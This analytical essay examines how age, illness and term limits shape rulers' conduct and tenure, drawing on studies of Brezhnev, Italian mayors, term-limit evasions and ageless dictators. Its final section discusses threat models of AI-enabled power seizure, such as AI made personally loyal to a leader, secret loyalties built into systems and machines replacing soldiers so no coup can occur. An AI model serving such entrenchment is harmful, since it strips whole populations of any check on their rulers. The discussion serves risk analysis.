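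Ben Ali's move fits the theory better than the behaviour of Brezhnev's colleagues. The theory assumes a supporter needs a living ruler to reward him. But officials who can govern in a sick ruler's name may do better under him than under a healthy successor. They may also disagree about who should succeed him. In 1982 the CIA's *USSR Monthly Review* judged that the lead in the contest to succeed Brezhnev had changed at least twice in seven months, largely because of deaths and illness among the other leaders.

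### Are old rulers erratic?

Serious illness seems to make leaders worse in different ways. Bourguiba's dismissals and the Shah's wavering both look erratic, though the Shah was only in his late fifties. Wilson became more rigid, Churchill stuck to familiar subjects, and Brezhnev withdrew from much of his work.

These cases provide even less evidence about healthy old rulers. McDermott and Owen chose leaders because they were ill, while Bueno de Mesquita and Smith measured removals and growth. To test the claim directly, researchers could count how often a ruler abandons a policy within a year of announcing it, or dismisses ministers he has just appointed, and check whether the rate rises with age. They would need to allow for crises, which force rulers of any age to change course, and to separate healthy rulers from sick ones.

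People differ more from one another as they age, so we would expect conduct to vary more among ten 80-year-old rulers than among ten 50-year-olds. That variation could make old rulers seem erratic as a group even if each one behaved consistently from year to year.

### Age limits and fitness tests

In a July 2026 poll of 2,006 registered US voters, 83% supported a maximum age for members of Congress and 79% supported one for presidents (Change Research, *Voters Back Age Limits for Government Officials*, 2026). Most also wanted compulsory health and cognitive evaluations. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, says that 32 states already have maximum ages for judges. The Harvard Gazette (2025) notes that a limit for federal politicians would require a constitutional amendment.

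The Jesuit magazine America (2026) argues in an editorial that an age limit is no more ageist than the existing minimum age of 35 for presidents. It also praises leaders who resign voluntarily, such as the two heads of the Jesuit order who stepped down at 79 and 80.

But an age limit of 75 would have missed much of the harm described above. It wouldn't have affected Wilson or the Shah, and it would have removed Brezhnev only eleven months before he died, though it would have prevented Churchill's second premiership and ended Bourguiba's rule nine years earlier. It would also exclude many people whose minds are sound.

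Leaders and candidates could be tested individually. Owen proposed an independent medical examination for anyone running for president or prime minister, and thought that some sick candidates would then decide not to run. Park favours a commission of doctors that would examine candidates and monitor presidents in office. A 2024 article, *Cognitive decline and political leadership*, supports cognitive assessments, particularly for candidates. It says an amendment making them compulsory would probably get little support, but notes that politicians often follow customs that no law requires.

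Cognitive tests are sometimes wrong. If 150 of 1,000 candidates over 65 had mild cognitive impairment, a test that detects 80% of impaired people and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones would flag 120 impaired candidates and 85 healthy ones. About four in ten of those who failed would be healthy, so a failed test should lead to a fuller examination rather than automatic exclusion. A test before an election also can't detect a stroke that happens two years later.

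Someone also has to act on the result. Wilson's doctors, Grayson and Dercum, knew how ill he was and protected him. In an autocracy, a doctor who reports that the ruler is failing may set off a coup, and a ruler who understands this will choose doctors for their discretion. The doctors who declared Tunisia's president unfit did so for Ben Ali, who wanted the job and then held it for 23 years.

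## Why limit terms of office, and do the limits work?

A term limit is easier to apply than a fitness test, because anyone can count the years. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) reports that 43% of the world's constitutions limit how long the executive may serve. Among countries that elect their president directly, the share is over 60%. The most common limit is two terms. Some countries, such as Paraguay, allow only one, and others let a president return after someone else has served a term.

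### The case for rotation in office

Ancient Greeks and Romans rotated their most important elected offices so that nobody could become entrenched (Coviello and Gagliarducci, 2017, *Tenure in Office and Public Procurement*). Thomas Jefferson wanted rotation in the Continental Congress, which governed the American states during their revolution, and thought the lack of a term limit was one of the worst defects of the US Constitution. As president, he told the Vermont legislature in 1807 that his four-year office would become one for life unless the constitution or custom limited how long a president could serve. He left after two terms. The followers of Andrew Jackson, president from 1829 to 1837, also argued that long service made officials corrupt.

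Basu supports a two-term limit because a ruler who leaves early has done fewer things that make leaving dangerous. In the example based on Larcom and colleagues' model, a greedy ruler took rents of 3 a year and turned to repression in year 16, when his stock of wrongdoings passed 12. If he had left after eight years, his stock would have been 8.5, and he would never have faced an opposition. He would also have left before his supporters grew as loyal as those in Melnick and colleagues' life-cycle model. A new ruler also usually brings in new advisers, who have little reason to hide the old one's mistakes.

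Versteeg and colleagues also argue that a sitting president has an unfair advantage over challengers because voters already know his name. Over several terms, they add, he can fill the courts and government agencies with loyal appointees, until hardly anyone is left to check him.

In an autocracy with term limits, ambitious politicians know that the top job will fall vacant, so they can work their way up through the party instead of plotting a coup. Mexico had eleven presidents between 1938 and 2000, all from the same party, which kept power for over seventy years. Each left after a single six-year term. Term limits can therefore make an autocracy last longer.

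### Hamilton's case against limits

Alexander Hamilton disagreed with Jefferson. In March 1788, while the states were deciding whether to ratify the Constitution, Hamilton, in *Federalist No. 72*, predicted that a term limit would have five bad effects:

- A president who can't earn another term has less reason to govern well.
- A greedy one will steal as much as he can before he goes, and an ambitious one may try to seize power illegally.
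- The country loses the experience he has gained.
- It may have to do without him in an emergency.
- Policy becomes unstable, because a change of president brings a change of policy.

Hamilton also argued in *Federalist 72* that a president won't begin a great project if he has to leave before he can finish it. For much the same reason, Olson's stationary bandit builds a road only if he expects to stay.

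The ruler in the example above, who has funds of 4 a year, illustrates the prediction about greed. If he has to leave after eight years and expects no punishment, he may as well take everything, for a total of 32 instead of 24. The limit would make him steal more, but his stock of wrongdoings would reach 11.4, still just below the threshold, so he would leave without having used repression.

Hamilton was thinking of a president whom voters could remove. An autocrat doesn't have to govern well to win another term, so a term limit takes away much less of his incentive to govern well.

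Some evidence suggests that experience matters. Coviello and Gagliarducci cite a 2006 study by Gerard Padró i Miquel and James Snyder, in which North Carolina's legislators became much more effective as they served longer, according to colleagues, lobbyists and journalists. They also cite Ernesto Dal Bó and Martín Rossi, who studied a lottery that gave some members of Argentina's lower house four-year terms and others two-year terms. Members with four-year terms attended more often and achieved more. But going from two years to four is very different from going from ten to thirty, and legislators have much less power to abuse than presidents do.

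### Italian mayors and public contracts

To test whether tenure does harm, Coviello and Gagliarducci studied 28,058 public works auctions in Italian towns between 2000 and 2005. Firms bid by offering a rebate, a percentage off the maximum price the town's engineer calculates. A lower rebate means the town pays more.

They used two comparisons. The first, a regression discontinuity design, compared towns where the mayor narrowly won another term with towns where the mayor narrowly lost to a newcomer. The second used a reform of March 1993, which limited mayors to two terms but didn't count terms begun before it, so a mayor who first won office just before the reform could serve one more term than a mayor who first won just after it. The table shows the estimated effect of one extra term.

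| Outcome | Close elections | 1993 reform |
|---|---|---|
| Number of bidders | down 11.5% | down 16.7% |
| Winning rebate | down 5.7% | down 9.9% |
| Chance that a firm from the region wins | up 5% | no clear change |
| Largest share of contracts going to one firm | up 25.6% | up 36.7% |

These are relative changes, so a fall of 5.7% reduces an average rebate of 12.9% to about 12.2%. Coviello and Gagliarducci calculate that an average contract of €540,000 costs about €3,400 (0.6%) more under a mayor who has served an extra term.

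The close elections don't separate the effect of long tenure from the effect of being in a last term very well, because all the newcomers could run again but only 24 of the 1,737 returning mayors could. Coviello and Gagliarducci adjust for this, but 24 mayors is a small sample. The reform is more helpful because it mainly compares second-term mayors with third-term mayors, and most mayors in both groups couldn't run again. Its results are in the same direction, so long tenure itself probably did some of the harm.

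Coviello and Gagliarducci think that mayors and contractors need time to find partners for corrupt deals. Suppose 20% of contractors would pay a bribe, and a corrupt mayor gets to know one contractor each term. His chance of having found a willing partner rises from 20% in his first term to 36% in his second and 49% in his third.

The two economists have no direct evidence of bribery, and experienced mayors might be paying more for better work. But each extra term added about a month to the delay in finishing projects, and towns with long-serving mayors paid more even for standard goods. These mayors also relied more on a single official to run their auctions, while newly elected mayors were more likely to replace that official. This supports the argument that a change of leader also brings changes in the people around him.

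### Why mayors may behave worse in their last term

Other studies support Hamilton. Timothy Besley and Anne Case (1995) compared US governors who could run again with those who couldn't because of term limits. Under Democrats in their last term, taxes and spending were higher, and state incomes were lower. Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan (2011) used government audits in Brazil and found more corruption under mayors who couldn't run again than under those who could.

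Coviello and Gagliarducci point out that most research of this kind does not separate the effect of long tenure from the effect of being unable to run again, because politicians in their last term have usually also served longer. James Alt, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Shanna Rose (2011) separated the two by using differences between US states. A governor might be in his last term after four years in one state and after eight in another. They found that governors did better when they could run again, and that governors who had won re-election did better than those in their first term. Experience may explain the second result, but it could also arise because voters had already removed some of the worst governors.

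In Italy, mayors in their last term did slightly better than others with the same tenure, and their auctions attracted about 10% more bidders. Coviello and Gagliarducci suggest that many of them still had careers to protect. After reaching the limit, 46% won another post in the same local government, such as a seat on the council. Mayors of small towns, who had less chance of reaching higher office, did worse in their last term.

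A term limit can prevent the harm of long tenure but make the last term worse. Suppose a ruler does no harm in his first term, 1 unit in his second, 2 in his third and so on, plus 2 extra units in any term he knows is his last.

| Rule | Harm in each term | Average |
|---|---|---|
| No limit, loses office after 3 terms | 0, 1, 2 | 1 |
| Two-term limit | 0, 3 | 1.5 |
| No limit, loses office after 6 terms | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2.5 |

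With these numbers, a term limit does more good than harm only if rulers would otherwise stay for more than four terms. A limit might be a bad idea for American governors, whom voters often replace anyway, but a good one for presidents who would otherwise rule for thirty years. But we don't know whether the harm from long tenure keeps growing at the same rate after the third term, because very few of the Italian mayors served longer than that.

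### How presidents evade limits

A term limit can't do any good if the ruler ignores or abolishes it. Versteeg and colleagues looked at 234 cases since 2000, in 106 countries, in which a president reached the end of his last permitted term. About a third of these presidents tried to stay in office, and outside the strongest democracies about half tried to.

None of the presidents who tried to stay in office openly defied the constitution. Algeria's president Abdelaziz Bouteflika, for example, raised legislators' pay just before they voted to lift his term limit. The table shows the methods presidents used. Two of the shares come from an article by the same researchers in Defense One (2020). The shares total more than 100%, presumably because some presidents tried more than one method.

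| Method | Share of attempts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | 66% | Failed in 40% of cases |
| Ask a court to interpret the limit away | about 15% | Failed once |
| Write a new constitution and start counting again | about 8% | Never failed |
| Install a successor he can control | about 21% together with delaying elections | Failed in two-thirds of cases |
| Delay the election | see above | Failed in about a third of cases |

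The best-known successor of this kind is Dmitry Medvedev, who was president of Russia from 2008 to 2012 while Putin, as prime minister, remained in charge. Sudan's Omar al-Bashir introduced two new constitutions, each of which restarted the count of his terms. Rulers can also abolish age limits. Freedom House (2026) reports that Djibouti's parliament removed its age ceiling for presidential candidates in October 2025 so that Ismail Omar Guelleh, in office since 1999, could run for a sixth term.

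About a third of presidents' attempts to outstay their term limits failed. If a third of presidents tried, about two in nine succeeded. Outside the strongest democracies, the share was probably closer to one in three. Most presidents therefore left on time, although some would have left even without a limit.

We can't tell from the failure rates which method works best. A president who controls the judges will go to court, and one who can get a whole new constitution passed is probably strong enough to succeed by other means too.

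### Presidents with too much to lose

Baturo (2010), in *The Stakes of Losing Office, Term Limits and Democracy*, argues that whether presidents give up power depends on what they would lose by leaving. Office is worth more where the state is large and corruption is common. Leaving is worse for a president who is likely to lose his wealth or his immunity from prosecution.

We can describe this choice with a simple calculation, which isn't Baturo's own. Let x be the value of staying in office, y the value of leaving on time, and f the value of trying to stay and failing. If the attempt succeeds with probability s, the president will try if

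sx + (1 − s)f > y

Suppose that staying in office is worth x = 10 to a president and a failed attempt to stay is worth f = 0. A president who expects a comfortable retirement, with y = 8, will try to stay only if his chance of success is above 80%. One who expects prison, with y = 3, will try if it is above 30%. Presidents who tried succeeded about two-thirds of the time, so at those odds the first would retire and the second would try to stay.

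Frederick Chiluba of Zambia gave up his attempt to win a third term in 2001 after strong opposition, and prosecutors later charged him with corruption. A Zambian court acquitted him in 2009, but other presidents could see that leaving office had exposed him to prosecution. Joaquim Chissano of Mozambique, by contrast, received a prize of about £2.5 million for good leadership after he stepped down.

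If Baturo is right, term limits are most likely to fail against the rulers who have done the most wrong. But a limit that works the first time may be easier to enforce on later presidents, because a president who leaves after eight years has had less time to commit crimes he needs to hide.

### Is there more repression after an evasion?

Jang's 2022 dissertation at the University of California, Merced, *Political Institution, Information, and Authoritarianism*, tested whether rulers of autocracies between 1960 and 2010 cracked down after abolishing their term limits, as opponents often expect. Rulers evaded the limits at least once in 35 of the 69 autocracies that had presidential term limits, and only two attempts failed.

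Jang studied 32 cases in which rulers evaded term limits. He compared each with autocracies that had no evasion but had similar levels of repression, wealth and conflict over the previous three years. He distinguished overt repression, such as torture and political imprisonment, from control of information, such as censorship. Overt repression targets opponents the government has already identified. Jang expected rulers to rely on censorship instead, because evading term limits mainly angers ordinary people who aren't yet organised.

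The next table shows the changes in standard deviations. An asterisk marks results that are unlikely to be due to chance.

| | Overt repression after 1 year | Overt repression after 2 years | Control of information after 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler extended the limit (20 cases) | up 0.14* | up 0.12 | up 0.19* |
| Ruler abolished the limit (12 cases) | down 0.17 | down 0.21 | up 0.03 |

Jang concludes that evading term limits leads to more control of information. Overt repression also rose in the year of an extension and was still higher a year later, so Jang's conclusion that evasions do not increase it is too reassuring about extensions. Jang says the increase disappears after two years, but the estimate is nearly as large by then, though much less certain.

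Surprisingly, abolishing the limit had less effect than extending it. Jang argues that abolition is harder, so a ruler who manages it shows his strength and discourages people from protesting. But with only 12 abolitions, the gap in control of information between the two groups could easily be due to chance. People may also censor themselves after an abolition, which the data would miss.

The comparison also doesn't match rulers by tenure. Rulers who evade a limit have usually just finished their last permitted term, so some of the extra repression could come from their longer time in office. And two years is too short to show an evasion's full effect. If it lets a ruler stay for another twenty years, most of the harm may come much later.

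### China in 2018

China's 1982 constitution limited the president to two consecutive five-year terms. The limit never applied to Deng Xiaoping, who dominated the country without being president. In March 2018 the National People's Congress abolished the limit by 2,958 votes to 2, so that Xi Jinping could remain president after his second term.

Xi's real power came from leading the Communist Party and the armed forces, and neither the state constitution nor the party's charter limited his terms in those posts. He could have handed the presidency to an ally and gone on ruling. Versteeg and colleagues use this case to show why even autocrats change term limits. The Chinese government routinely violates its constitution's promise of free speech without amending it, because officials can argue about what free speech means. A limit on the number of terms is too clear to reinterpret in that way.

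Xi began his third term as president in 2023. He is now 73, and no limit requires him to leave office. The two-term limit had lasted 36 years, and Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao had both left the presidency after two terms. But Jiang kept control of the armed forces for more than a year afterward, so a ruler may keep some power even when he obeys a limit.

### El Salvador in 2025

El Salvador's constitution barred presidents from serving two terms in a row. Nayib Bukele took office in 2019, and his party won a large majority in the legislature in 2021. That May the new legislators replaced the judges of the constitutional court, and in September the new judges ruled that he could run again. He won the 2024 election with about 85% of the vote.

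*The Threat to Latin American Term Limits* (2025) places El Salvador alongside Bolivia, Honduras and Nicaragua, where presidents' allies also used the courts against term limits. They argue that the limits violate human rights protected by treaty, such as the right to stand for election. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights rejected this argument in 2021, advising that nobody has a right to indefinite re-election.

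El Salvador's legislature abolished presidential term limits on 31 July 2025. It also lengthened the president's term from five years to six, ended the second round of voting and moved the next election from 2029 to 2027. Until January of that year, a constitutional amendment needed approval from two successive legislatures, which gave voters a chance to replace the legislators before the change took effect. Bukele's party then removed that requirement. He can now run in 2027 and in every election after that.

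Bukele was very popular, mainly because the murder rate had collapsed under his rule, although his government had also jailed tens of thousands of people without trial. His supporters could fairly say that a term limit would have stopped them from choosing the president they wanted. Limits are meant to do this, since an unpopular president would probably lose a fair election anyway. *On the Evasion of Executive Term Limits* (Ginsburg, Melton and Elkins, 2011) describes a limit as a commitment that voters make in advance, which restricts their ability to keep a popular leader later.

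### What makes a limit hold

Stricter wording doesn't seem to be enough to protect term limits. Honduras had what Ginsburg and colleagues call a "poison pill", a clause aimed at anyone who proposed to end the limit. The clause helped to cause a constitutional crisis in 2009, when President Manuel Zelaya called for a referendum that might have allowed his re-election and soldiers put him on a plane out of the country. Six years later the Supreme Court set aside the ban on re-election, and another president, Juan Orlando Hernández, won a second term in 2017.

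Courts rarely stop presidents from evading term limits. Versteeg and colleagues found only one that had, in Colombia in 2010, when judges blocked a third term for Álvaro Uribe. Niger's court also ruled against its president, Mamadou Tandja, in 2009, but he dissolved it and stayed in office until soldiers overthrew him the next year. In 30% of successful evasions, courts helped the president. This record may understate the value of courts, because a president who expects an independent court to stop him may never try. But a court can protect a limit only if the president can't replace the judges or ignore them.

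Most failed attempts to amend term limits met widespread public resistance. Protesters set fire to the parliament building during the failed attempts in Burkina Faso in 2014 and Paraguay in 2017. Versteeg and colleagues think resistance works best when parties, unions, students, businesses and clergy join in. A clear limit helps them because everyone can see when the president is about to break it. But presidents who expect large protests may not try to change the limit. Those who do try may give up because their own allies desert them during the protests, so the protests may not be the only reason these attempts failed.

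A ruler's allies can also enforce a term limit where protest is dangerous. Many politicians in Mexico's ruling party hoped to be the next president, which they could become only if the current one left. By 2018 no one in China's leadership was strong enough to demand a turn as leader. A limit is therefore more likely to hold if the ruler hasn't gained control of his party and army. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda found that many dictators begin taking this control in their first year.

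The ruler also needs an acceptable life after office. *Constitutional End Games* (Dixon and Landau, 2020) argues that presidents are more likely to obey a limit that lets them return after a break, because they don't have to give up power forever. Russia had a limit of this kind, and Putin used it to come back in 2012. Immunity from prosecution could also persuade a president to leave, but if he knows from the start that he will have it, he has less reason to avoid crimes in office.

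## How much longer would rulers last if they did not age?

Rulers who evade term limits still grow old. Paul Biya has been president of Cameroon for nearly 44 years, longer than 13 other national leaders have been alive, according to Pew Research Center's *As Trump turns 80* (2026). He is 93, so he is unlikely to rule for much longer. A treatment that stopped ageing could let rulers like him stay in power longer, and some rulers are interested. In September 2025 a microphone picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about living for ever, as Krotoski (2025) recounts in *To them, ageing is a technical problem*.

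Nobody has such a treatment, so researchers have to work out its effects from rulers who did age.

### Why dictators are getting older

Seven of the ten oldest leaders in Pew Research Center's survey of 186 countries govern countries that Freedom House rates "not free". Ritchie's *One in ten people are older than 65* found that none of the 25 leaders of liberal democracies in its data had served more than ten years, while some autocrats had served more than forty.

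Since 1950 the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65, while that of democratic leaders has stayed near 55. Nyrup tests three explanations: medicine keeps dictators alive longer, they have become better at avoiding removal, or they are older when they take power. He finds more support for the first two.

If every ruler has the same chance h of losing power each year, and conditions stay the same for long enough, the rulers in office at any moment will have served 1/h years on average. If dictators always take power at 45, their average age can rise from 55 to 65 only if their average time served so far doubles from 10 years to 20. Their yearly risk of losing power would therefore have to halve, from 10% to 5%.

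Nyrup supports the claim that this trend does harm with theoretical arguments and two statistical methods. Matching compares cases that are alike in other respects, such as an old dictator and a younger one in similar countries. Difference-in-differences compares how two groups change over time.

Neither matching nor difference-in-differences easily isolates the effect of age. Old dictators have usually ruled for longer than young ones, so comparing them across countries matched by wealth and region could still mean comparing long tenures with short ones. Difference-in-differences works best when something changes suddenly, but the age of a country's leader changes suddenly only when someone else takes over, and then much else changes too.

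### Sandberg's estimate of four more years

Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, has estimated that if authoritarian leaders didn't age, they would stay in power about four years longer on average than the 12 or so years they do now. He described the estimate in an interview, *Oxford’s Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* (Wiblin and Harris 2018).

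He used a Cox proportional hazards model, which is a standard way to estimate how a characteristic affects the risk of an event. In its simplest form,

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(βa)

where t is the ruler's years in office, a is his age, h₀(t) is the part of the risk that depends only on tenure, and β measures the effect of age. If β were 0.02, for example, a ruler 20 years older than another with the same tenure would have a 49% higher risk of losing power. To imagine a ruler who doesn't age, we can keep a fixed while t continues to rise.

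This approach compares rulers who took power at different ages, so it could mistake other differences between them for effects of ageing.

Sandberg argues that the gain is small because few dictators die of natural causes. Most lose power to the people around them, who have power of their own and may get tired of waiting. The risk of losing power is high at first, drops as the ruler gets rid of his competitors, and later rises slowly, partly because of ageing.

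If we ignore those variations and assume a constant yearly risk h, the average tenure is 1/h. An average of 12 years means a yearly risk of 8.3%, and an average of 16 means 6.25%. On these figures, ageing accounts for only about a quarter of the risk. But if the risk from other causes were 1% a year, ageless rulers would last 100 years on average, and if it were 0.1%, they would last 1,000.

Sandberg's estimate therefore holds only if rivals would remove ageless rulers about as often as they removed past rulers. Nyrup's work is a reason to doubt this, because if dictators have become better at staying in power since 1950, today's dictators face less risk of removal than the historical record suggests.

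The economist Bryan Caplan is much more pessimistic than Sandberg. Wiblin and Harris report that he gave an 80% chance that Stalin would still be ruling Russia if Stalin had never aged. Stalin died in 1953, 65 years before the interview. With a 6.25% risk of losing power each year, he would have had only a 1.5% chance of lasting that long. Caplan's estimate implies a yearly risk of about 0.34%.

The two estimates may be less contradictory than they look, because Sandberg's is for an average dictator, whereas Stalin had ruled for about a quarter of a century and had killed most of the people who could have replaced him. Still, 0.34% is an extremely low risk, and nobody can check it against experience, since no ruler has governed a modern state for 90 years.

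### The few who would last very long

*Increased Longevity and Immortal Dictators*, an article on a site that supports longevity research, lists rulers who were overthrown, such as Nicolae Ceaușescu and Idi Amin. It says that although Stalin and Castro survived into old age, they would probably not have escaped assassination indefinitely. Any constant risk of assassination, however small, would eventually kill a ruler who did not age, but at 1% a year this would take a century on average.

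A commenter in the online discussion *Forever Leaders* points out that the variation between rulers matters more than Sandberg's average. Agelessness would not have helped a ruler who was assassinated after two weeks, but it would probably have helped Stalin. An average gain of four years across 100 rulers could mean that each ruler gained four years, or that two gained 200 years each and the rest gained nothing.

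A cure for ageing would probably most help personalist rulers who have already been in power for a long time. A researcher told Meduza (2023) that personalist rulers are often at risk of a coup in their early years, but that those who have lasted 20 years, as Putin has, are most likely to leave office by dying.

Suppose that every ruler takes power at 50 and has a 12% chance of being removed in each of his first ten years. About 28 out of 100 are still in power after ten years, and their risk of removal is lower from then on. Suppose also that ageing kills anyone still in power at 80. The table compares three possible levels of the risk of removal after year 10.

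| Yearly risk of removal after year 10 | Average tenure if rulers die at 80 | Average tenure if they never age |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 10 years | 15 years |
| 1% | 11 years | 34 years |
| 0.1% | 12 years | 285 years |

The average gain in the first row is five years, similar to Sandberg's result. But 85 of the 100 rulers gain nothing, because rivals remove them before they turn 80. The other 15 rule for another 33 years on average.

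The middle column hardly changes from row to row. While rulers age, a world in which established dictators are nearly impossible to remove looks much like one in which they are moderately secure. Researchers could look for the difference among rulers who have served more than ten years, but there are few of them, and old age eventually removes even the most secure. The historical record is therefore a poor guide to which row is correct, although the rows differ by centuries in how long rulers would last if they did not age.

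### Would rivals still wait?

Rivals may also be more likely to rebel if they know that a ruler won't age. *Alternation through Death* suggests that opponents now wait for an old dictator to die. They would have no reason to wait for an ageless one, and neither would a crown prince who would otherwise have inherited the throne at 50. The risk of removal could then be higher than Sandberg assumed.

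Supporters might become more loyal, however. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith argue that supporters desert dying rulers because they no longer expect future rewards. If so, they would have less reason to desert an ageless ruler, who could keep rewarding them for centuries. If he also controlled the treatment, he could reserve it for loyal officials, which would be a stronger incentive than a salary. But officials who expected to live for centuries would also have more to lose from a purge, and might try to overthrow him first if they thought one was coming.

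Sandberg's model estimates how age affects the loss of power by any route, so it should account for past desertions of ailing rulers. It can't account for how opponents and supporters would react to a ruler who didn't age, because there has never been one. We don't know which group's reaction would be stronger.

### What happens when an autocrat dies

The harm from longer lives also depends on whether an autocrat's death improves anything. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2016), in *When Dictators Die*, conclude that it seldom does. They studied all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012, and in 87% of cases the regime was still intact a year later, according to *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016), a news release about the study. They report in a summary for Good Authority that 76% of the regimes were still in power after five years. An article on the same research, republished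 by Madan, gives a survival rate of 92% and reports that coups, elections and other ways of replacing an autocrat bring down the regime about half the time.

Their explanation, which ScienceBlog quotes, is that a dictator who keeps power until he dies must still have loyal supporters. These supporters want to keep their privileges, so they have a strong reason to agree on a successor.

Comparing deaths with coups makes deaths look especially harmless, because people who organise a coup or a revolt often want to change the regime. It would be more useful to compare regimes whose old ruler died with similar regimes whose old ruler lived. The study's figures suggest that a ruler's death weakens a regime somewhat. About ten of the 79 regimes fell in the first year, a risk of about 13%, and about nine more fell over the next four years, or about 3% a year. Personalist regimes are more vulnerable,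 although the researcher Meduza interviewed said that even they survive the ruler's death about 80% of the time.

A ruler's death in office rarely brings democracy, but it can end the worst period of a dictatorship even when the regime survives. Good Authority defines a regime as the group in power and its rules for governing. By that definition the Chinese regime survived Mao's death, since the Communist Party stayed in charge, but Caplan (Econlib, 2005) writes that Deng Xiaoping then let people return to relatively normal lives. The Soviet regime also survived Stalin's death, but became less dependent on one man.

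In *The totalitarian threat*, Caplan (2008) treats lasting totalitarian rule as a possible global catastrophe and asks whether totalitarian regimes have been short-lived by nature or by luck. He thinks their survival depends on succession, and that contact with freer countries can demoralise potential successors. An ageless ruler would largely avoid this problem, since he wouldn't need a successor unless someone killed or overthrew him. But succession doesn't always weaken a regime. The North Korean regime has survived the deaths of two rulers, each of whom left power to his son.

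A successor can also be worse. Aubrey de Grey, who campaigns for research against ageing, has argued that people may be better off with a bad ruler they already have, citing Lenin, who was succeeded by Stalin. A reply in The New Atlantis argues that an immortal tyrant would probably get worse, because absolute power corrupts. The evidence for that is mixed, since rulers' conduct has sometimes improved late in a long tenure.

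A stronger reply to de Grey works even if rulers never change. An exceptionally cruel ruler's successor will probably be less cruel, because most people who could take over are less extreme. By the same reasoning, the death of an unusually mild autocrat will tend to make things worse. Agelessness would keep both kinds in power for longer. But cruel rulers would benefit more if, as Davenport and colleagues' figures imply, too little repression is riskier for a ruler than too much.

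### Longer lives and social change

In *Against Life Extension*, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama argues that people usually settle on their basic outlook by early adulthood and seldom change it much afterwards. Societies change partly because new generations replace old ones, so he thinks they would change more slowly if people lived much longer. He was already making this argument in 2002, when an article quoted in a mailing-list post (Broderick 2002) reported his fear that life extension would postpone social change in countries with ageing dictators.

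Caplan answered on Econlib that young people don't have to wait for their elders to die, because they can start a competing company if old chief executives won't give them a chance. That works in a market. His reply is weakest for dictatorships, which matter most here, because anyone who tries to start a competing government is likely to end up in prison.

Sandberg doubts that older societies are more rigid. He told Wiblin and Harris that the long-lived countries of northern Europe don't seem especially resistant to change. But northern Europe is a limited test, because its people still die and its voters regularly replace their leaders. Sandberg expects bigger problems in universities, where professors could keep their posts indefinitely, and suggests limiting people to a century in the same job. A university can enforce such a rule on a professor far more easily than a country can on a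 dictator.

Whether rulers who lived longer would grow more rigid depends largely on why people become rigid. If the cause is an ageing brain, a treatment that kept the brain young would remove part of Fukuyama's objection. If people instead become attached to what they have defended for decades, a healthy brain wouldn't help, and a ruler of 200 might be more stubborn than one of 80. Fukuyama also expects medicine to advance unevenly and keep people's bodies alive while their minds fail. In that case, a country could have a leader in Brezhnev's condition for thirty years instead of seven, while the people around the leader governed in his name.

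*No Country for Old Men* attributes slower growth to rulers' shrinking time horizons. An ageless ruler in good health would avoid this, so he might take better care of the economy, unless his rivals became more dangerous. But he would also have more reason to spend money on guards and informers, since he would lose centuries in power if he were overthrown.

Cotton-Barratt (2022), in *Against immortality?*, suspects that immortality will eventually be desirable but isn't yet. Waiting, however, means an enormous loss of life. Sandberg points out that about 100,000 people, very few of them dictators, die of age-related causes every day.

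## What carries over to a person who controls a superintelligence?

A dictator who never aged could still lose power to his generals, because they command the soldiers. He would be much safer if machines did the fighting and obeyed only him. Some researchers think AI could make this possible. Suppose that medicine has stopped ageing and that one person, or a very small group, controls a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual work. Suppose also that it reliably carries out their instructions.

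### How such rule could begin and last

*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes the fullest argument that such a regime could last. It was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think AI that could do every task as well and as cheaply as a person would be enough, even if it weren't superintelligent.

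Superintelligent AI could preserve a ruler's aims exactly, because a regime could store a digital mind that understood them and consult it about new situations. Keeping several copies would protect against errors. If each of three copies has an independent 1% chance of being corrupted in the same place, the chance that at least two are wrong is about 0.03%. AI systems could also staff the army, the police and the ministries, so no human official could stage a coup. A regime that already dominated the world would have the resources to watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from building a rival.

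Finnveden and colleagues are confident about preserving information and holding off rivals. They are less sure that people could give AI systems the intended aims, or that those aims would stay the same as the systems learned. They describe what is feasible, not what is likely. The same methods could also protect a democracy.

Tom Davidson, Finnveden and Rose Hadshar studied how someone might use AI to seize power. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, summarises the dangers they identified. A leader could have AI systems made loyal to him personally, someone could build a secret loyalty into them, or a small group could keep for itself the AI best at strategy, hacking or weapons design.

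The new ruler could make his power permanent in stages. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill imagines leaders who can hold power for ten years, use that time to secure another twenty, and then another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether it works depends on how quickly the risk of losing power falls. If the risk stays at 5% per stage, the ruler has about a 60% chance of getting through ten stages, or 10,230 years, but he will eventually lose power. If the risk starts at 5% and halves at every stage, he has about a 90% chance of never losing power.

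Much of this is conjecture. Nobody has built a superintelligence, shown how to make one reliably obedient or stopped human ageing. MacAskill says he isn't confident that the developments he describes will happen. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he puts the chance that AI progress will start accelerating explosively within ten years at over one in three. The economist Robin Hanson objects in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that even a power that dominated Earth would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years, but misrule could last a very long time before then.

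### Which mechanisms would survive?

The table applies the main explanations of rulers' conduct to a controller. The entries are inferences from theories about human politics, some of which have little evidence even for ordinary dictators.

| Mechanism | Effect of such control | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of punishment | Removed once control is complete, but perhaps stronger before then | Nobody could punish him, but he would have far more to lose |
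| Need for a coalition | Removed | Machines would do the work of soldiers and officials |
| Loyal but incompetent advisers | Removed if the AI really is obedient | A rival couldn't bribe it |
| Shortening horizons | Removed | He wouldn't expect to die of old age |
| Mental decline | Removed if the treatment protects the brain | He could still be rigid by habit or by choice |
| Psychological effects of power | Preserved, and probably strengthened | Nobody could make him listen or bargain |

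### Fear of punishment

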